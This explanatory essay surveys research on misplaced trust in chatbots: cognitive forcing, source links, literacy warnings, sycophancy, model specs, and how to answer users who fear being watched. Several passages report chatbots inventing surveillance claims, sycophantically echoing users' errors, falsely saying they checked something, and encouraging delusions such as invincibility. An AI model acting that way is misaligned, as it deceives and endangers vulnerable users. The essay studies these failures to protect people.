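One approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of cases.

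In one forcing design, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | Immediate explanation | Forcing design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | 64% | 48% | – |
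| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI wrong: got the whole swap right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| All questions: got the whole swap right | 35% | 33% | 17% |

Bad advice lowered people's accuracy in choosing what to remove by 41 percentage points, and forcing designs reduced that loss by 19 points. Over all the questions, forcing designs did no better than immediate explanations, so they may also have led people to reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

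*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people also tend to find the most effective designs frustrating. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore be reluctant to add them.

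A user can do something similar without the company's help by writing down how likely a worry seems before raising it. If the woman with the failing phone battery had written "maybe 1 in 1,000", she would have had a figure to return to once she realised the chatbot had no information about her phone. This doesn't help when a danger first appears in the chatbot's reply, because the user has had no chance to estimate its likelihood beforehand.

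### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* describes an experiment with 308 people. Participants agreed with an AI's wrong answers 78.2% of the time when it gave only the answer, and 68.2% when it added links. Links also raised agreement with right answers, from 67.2% to 73.4%.

People with links still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. Some of this gap may exist because careful people click more.

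Participants also noticed contradictions. One answer said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When an explanation contradicted itself, people accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the contradictions arose naturally, so other differences between the questions could account for part of the effect.

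Neither cue is of much use against a claim about secret watchers. A link to an article about phone-monitoring software shows that such software exists, not that it is on a particular phone. A story in which the watchers hide whenever someone looks for them is also consistent. A missing source is a better cue. In the same experiment, 29 people said they had rejected the AI's answer when it came without sources, which is the right response when a chatbot makes a claim about a van with no record of where the claim came from.

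### Teaching people about AI

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who understood chatbots better were also better at finding the right answer when a chatbot gave misleading information. That is a correlation, but a short warning can change how people respond to a chatbot. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences saying that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

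The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, though this was a small absolute effect of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference beyond the general warning. People's overall trust in AI hardly changed, which suggests the warning made them more careful about persuasion without putting them off chatbots altogether.

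Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Their warning that chatbots can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" might also seem like confirmation to a frightened user who already thinks a chatbot's maker is following him. A notice about access, such as "This program can't see or hear anything outside this chat", would be less likely to make him more suspicious, though it would need testing too.

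Longer training has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, then gave a final answer. The more wrong items people started with, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended.

Halfway through a ranking task with a chatbot, some participants learned techniques for avoiding sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism. After that, the chatbot was much less likely to put a wrong item at exactly the rank the user had given it. But it repeated users' wrong items about as often as before, and the users' final rankings were no better. The comparison group had also watched a video about sycophancy, so the result shows only the additional effect of the techniques.

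Leaving assumptions out of questions about personal worries seems sensible. If someone's phone battery keeps dying early, asking "What usually makes a phone battery die early?" gives a chatbot less to agree with than "Could someone be reading my messages?"

People who feel informed about AI may still be persuaded by it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than people who hadn't, but both groups rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion about the same. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) recommends measuring what people do as well as what they report. It found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot in a science task, at least in the short term.

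### Asking how the machine could know

Users can avoid much misplaced trust in claims about their own lives by asking how the machine could know them. If it could have used a source, such as a stored memory or a connected inbox, the user can look at the original message, page or email. If it had no source, the claim adds no evidence and gives the user no reason to change what they believed before. If a worry still matters after that, the user needs to check it outside the conversation.

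| What the chatbot says | Possible route | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone in another city logged in to your email" | A security alert in a connected inbox | The email provider's security page, opened directly |
| "Monitoring software is draining your battery" | None, unless a tool can examine the phone | The phone's battery settings |
| "Your manager has decided to dismiss you" | None, unless a message says so | The manager, or a union representative |
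| "I have passed this conversation to safety staff" | A reporting tool, if the company has given the chatbot one | The company's support page |

Asking the chatbot how it knows is no substitute for these steps, because a chatbot that invents a van can also invent camera footage of it. Suppose a chatbot says "Yes, I checked" 95% of the time when it has checked something and 60% of the time when it hasn't. That answer then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which is far too weak to support a frightening claim.

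Asking the same question again is not a much better check. When Meyer and colleagues asked each model their trivia questions three more times, one model repeated four of its nine errors in all three new answers, and the other repeated two of its eight. Someone who took three matching answers as proof would have believed those six errors.

*The Decision to Verify* suggests checking one AI tool against another. That can work for a question about history, where the second tool may search different pages, but not for a question about the woman's phone, because the second tool has no more access to it than the first.

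### What a chatbot can do

A well-designed chatbot could do much to reduce misplaced trust. If somebody asks whether an employer is reading their messages, it can say that it can't examine the phone, then give general facts about batteries and monitoring software. It should describe events in the user's life as facts only if the user or a tool has supplied them, and if a tool supplied them, it should show the record.

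It should also stop role-playing once a user takes the story as real. A user who goes outside to look for the van probably isn't just writing fiction. A chatbot that isn't sure can ask, "Are we still writing fiction?" Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in surveillance stories believes the story, and the chatbot recognises 90% of believers but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would interrupt about 22 writers for each believer it found. That seems reasonable, since the writers can answer in one word. If a user says the story is real, the chatbot needs to explain clearly that it made the story up.

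OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, now covers some of the causes of misplaced trust. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added guidance on delusions and mania in October 2025. In December 2025 it added principles for teenagers, which include refusing violent immersive role-play. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October 2026 revision organises the document around five values. One is honesty, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

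OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains an example close to the cases in which chatbots told people they were being watched. A distressed user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. In the unacceptable reply, the assistant agrees and also mentions hidden microphones, a tapped phone and cameras. In the acceptable one, it expresses sympathy, says it can't tell the user why the newscasters would single them out, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust. If the user is calmer, an acceptable reply is to ask whether there were times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. This is a good question because it prompts the user to look for evidence against the belief.

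The better reply in the newscaster example is easy to pick because newscasters can't read minds. The example gives little guidance on what to say when the belief could be true, such as that an employer is monitoring someone's phone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples added in the newest version have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Either approach could produce a chatbot that admits what it can't see, but only tests of its replies can show whether it does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

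*OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that, in expert evaluations, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Neither figure measures invented claims about surveillance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it also plans to add emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests for future models.

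A reduction of 42% or 52% still leaves about half of the bad replies. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a study in which a psychiatrist and a psychologist posed as patients, and ChatGPT-5 often encouraged their delusional ideas. It congratulated one who claimed to be invincible and able to walk through traffic. Later OpenAI models did much better than GPT-4o in tests on real delusional conversations. Nicholls and colleagues argue that other developers should now have to meet the standard set by the safer models they tested.

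### Letters and laws

Moore and colleagues report that in December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter made no new law, but attorneys general can sue companies under existing consumer protection laws. New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. Such a notice would have done little for Adam Hourican, who knew that Ani was an AI and believed it partly for that reason. The notice does not explain what information the program has no access to.

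### Users who really are being watched

Some people who tell a chatbot that someone is following them are right. If chatbots treated every such message as a possible delusion, they would fail people with violent former partners, who may already have had trouble getting others to believe them.

When a user fears being watched, a chatbot has no basis for saying either that somebody is watching or that nobody is. OpenAI's 2025 guidance on mental health conversations warns against dismissiveness and unrealistic reassurance. The chatbot can therefore respond without confirming or denying the threat.

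In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her former partner, who used to hit her, has turned up at three places she hadn't told him about. A good reply could begin, "That sounds frightening, and it's worth taking seriously. I can't examine your phone or car, so I don't know how he is finding you." This reply accepts what she saw and leaves open only how he found her, which neither she nor the chatbot knows.

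The reply could then suggest checking which people and devices can see her phone's location, and searching her car and bags for a tracker. It should advise her to look for help on a device he has never handled, because he may be able to monitor hers. It should also suggest contacting a domestic abuse service before she removes anything, since losing the tracker's signal could alert him. She could keep a dated record of each incident for the police. If he is outside now, the reply should begin by telling her to call the emergency number.

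The reply about the newscasters suggests that the experience may be a symptom of stress. Suggesting this in her case would be a serious mistake, because nothing she has described is impossible or even unusual.

The same approach suits the woman whose battery is failing, though the checks can be smaller. Nobody has threatened her, so checking the battery settings is a reasonable place to start. In both cases the chatbot can help without deciding whether the user is right.

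Checking can do harm if it never ends. A person with a delusion may search the car every night and become more frightened each time. The chatbot should suggest checks whose results depend on whether the fear is true, such as searching for a tracker rather than listening for odd noises. It should also say in advance what finding nothing would mean. If someone has already searched thoroughly and wants to search again, a mechanic, a friend or a doctor may be more useful than a longer list of checks. A person who visits can also see the street, which the chatbot can't.

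### Keeping the trust that is deserved

Reducing trust in everything chatbots say would also weaken their ability to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A GPT-4 Turbo chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

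Orchinik and Rand cite this study and another as evidence that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. If their own warning halved all persuasion, it might cut that 20% to 10%. They did not test this. They want future research to look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

One way to reduce misplaced trust is to tell users what a chatbot can't observe. Well-known conspiracy theories concern public events, so the relevant facts are in the chatbot's training data and the user can look them up. The chatbot therefore has some authority on those subjects, but none on whether a particular van is following a particular man. A notice that the program can't see or hear anything outside the chat would give him a reason to doubt its claims about the van, but not its claims about the moon landings.
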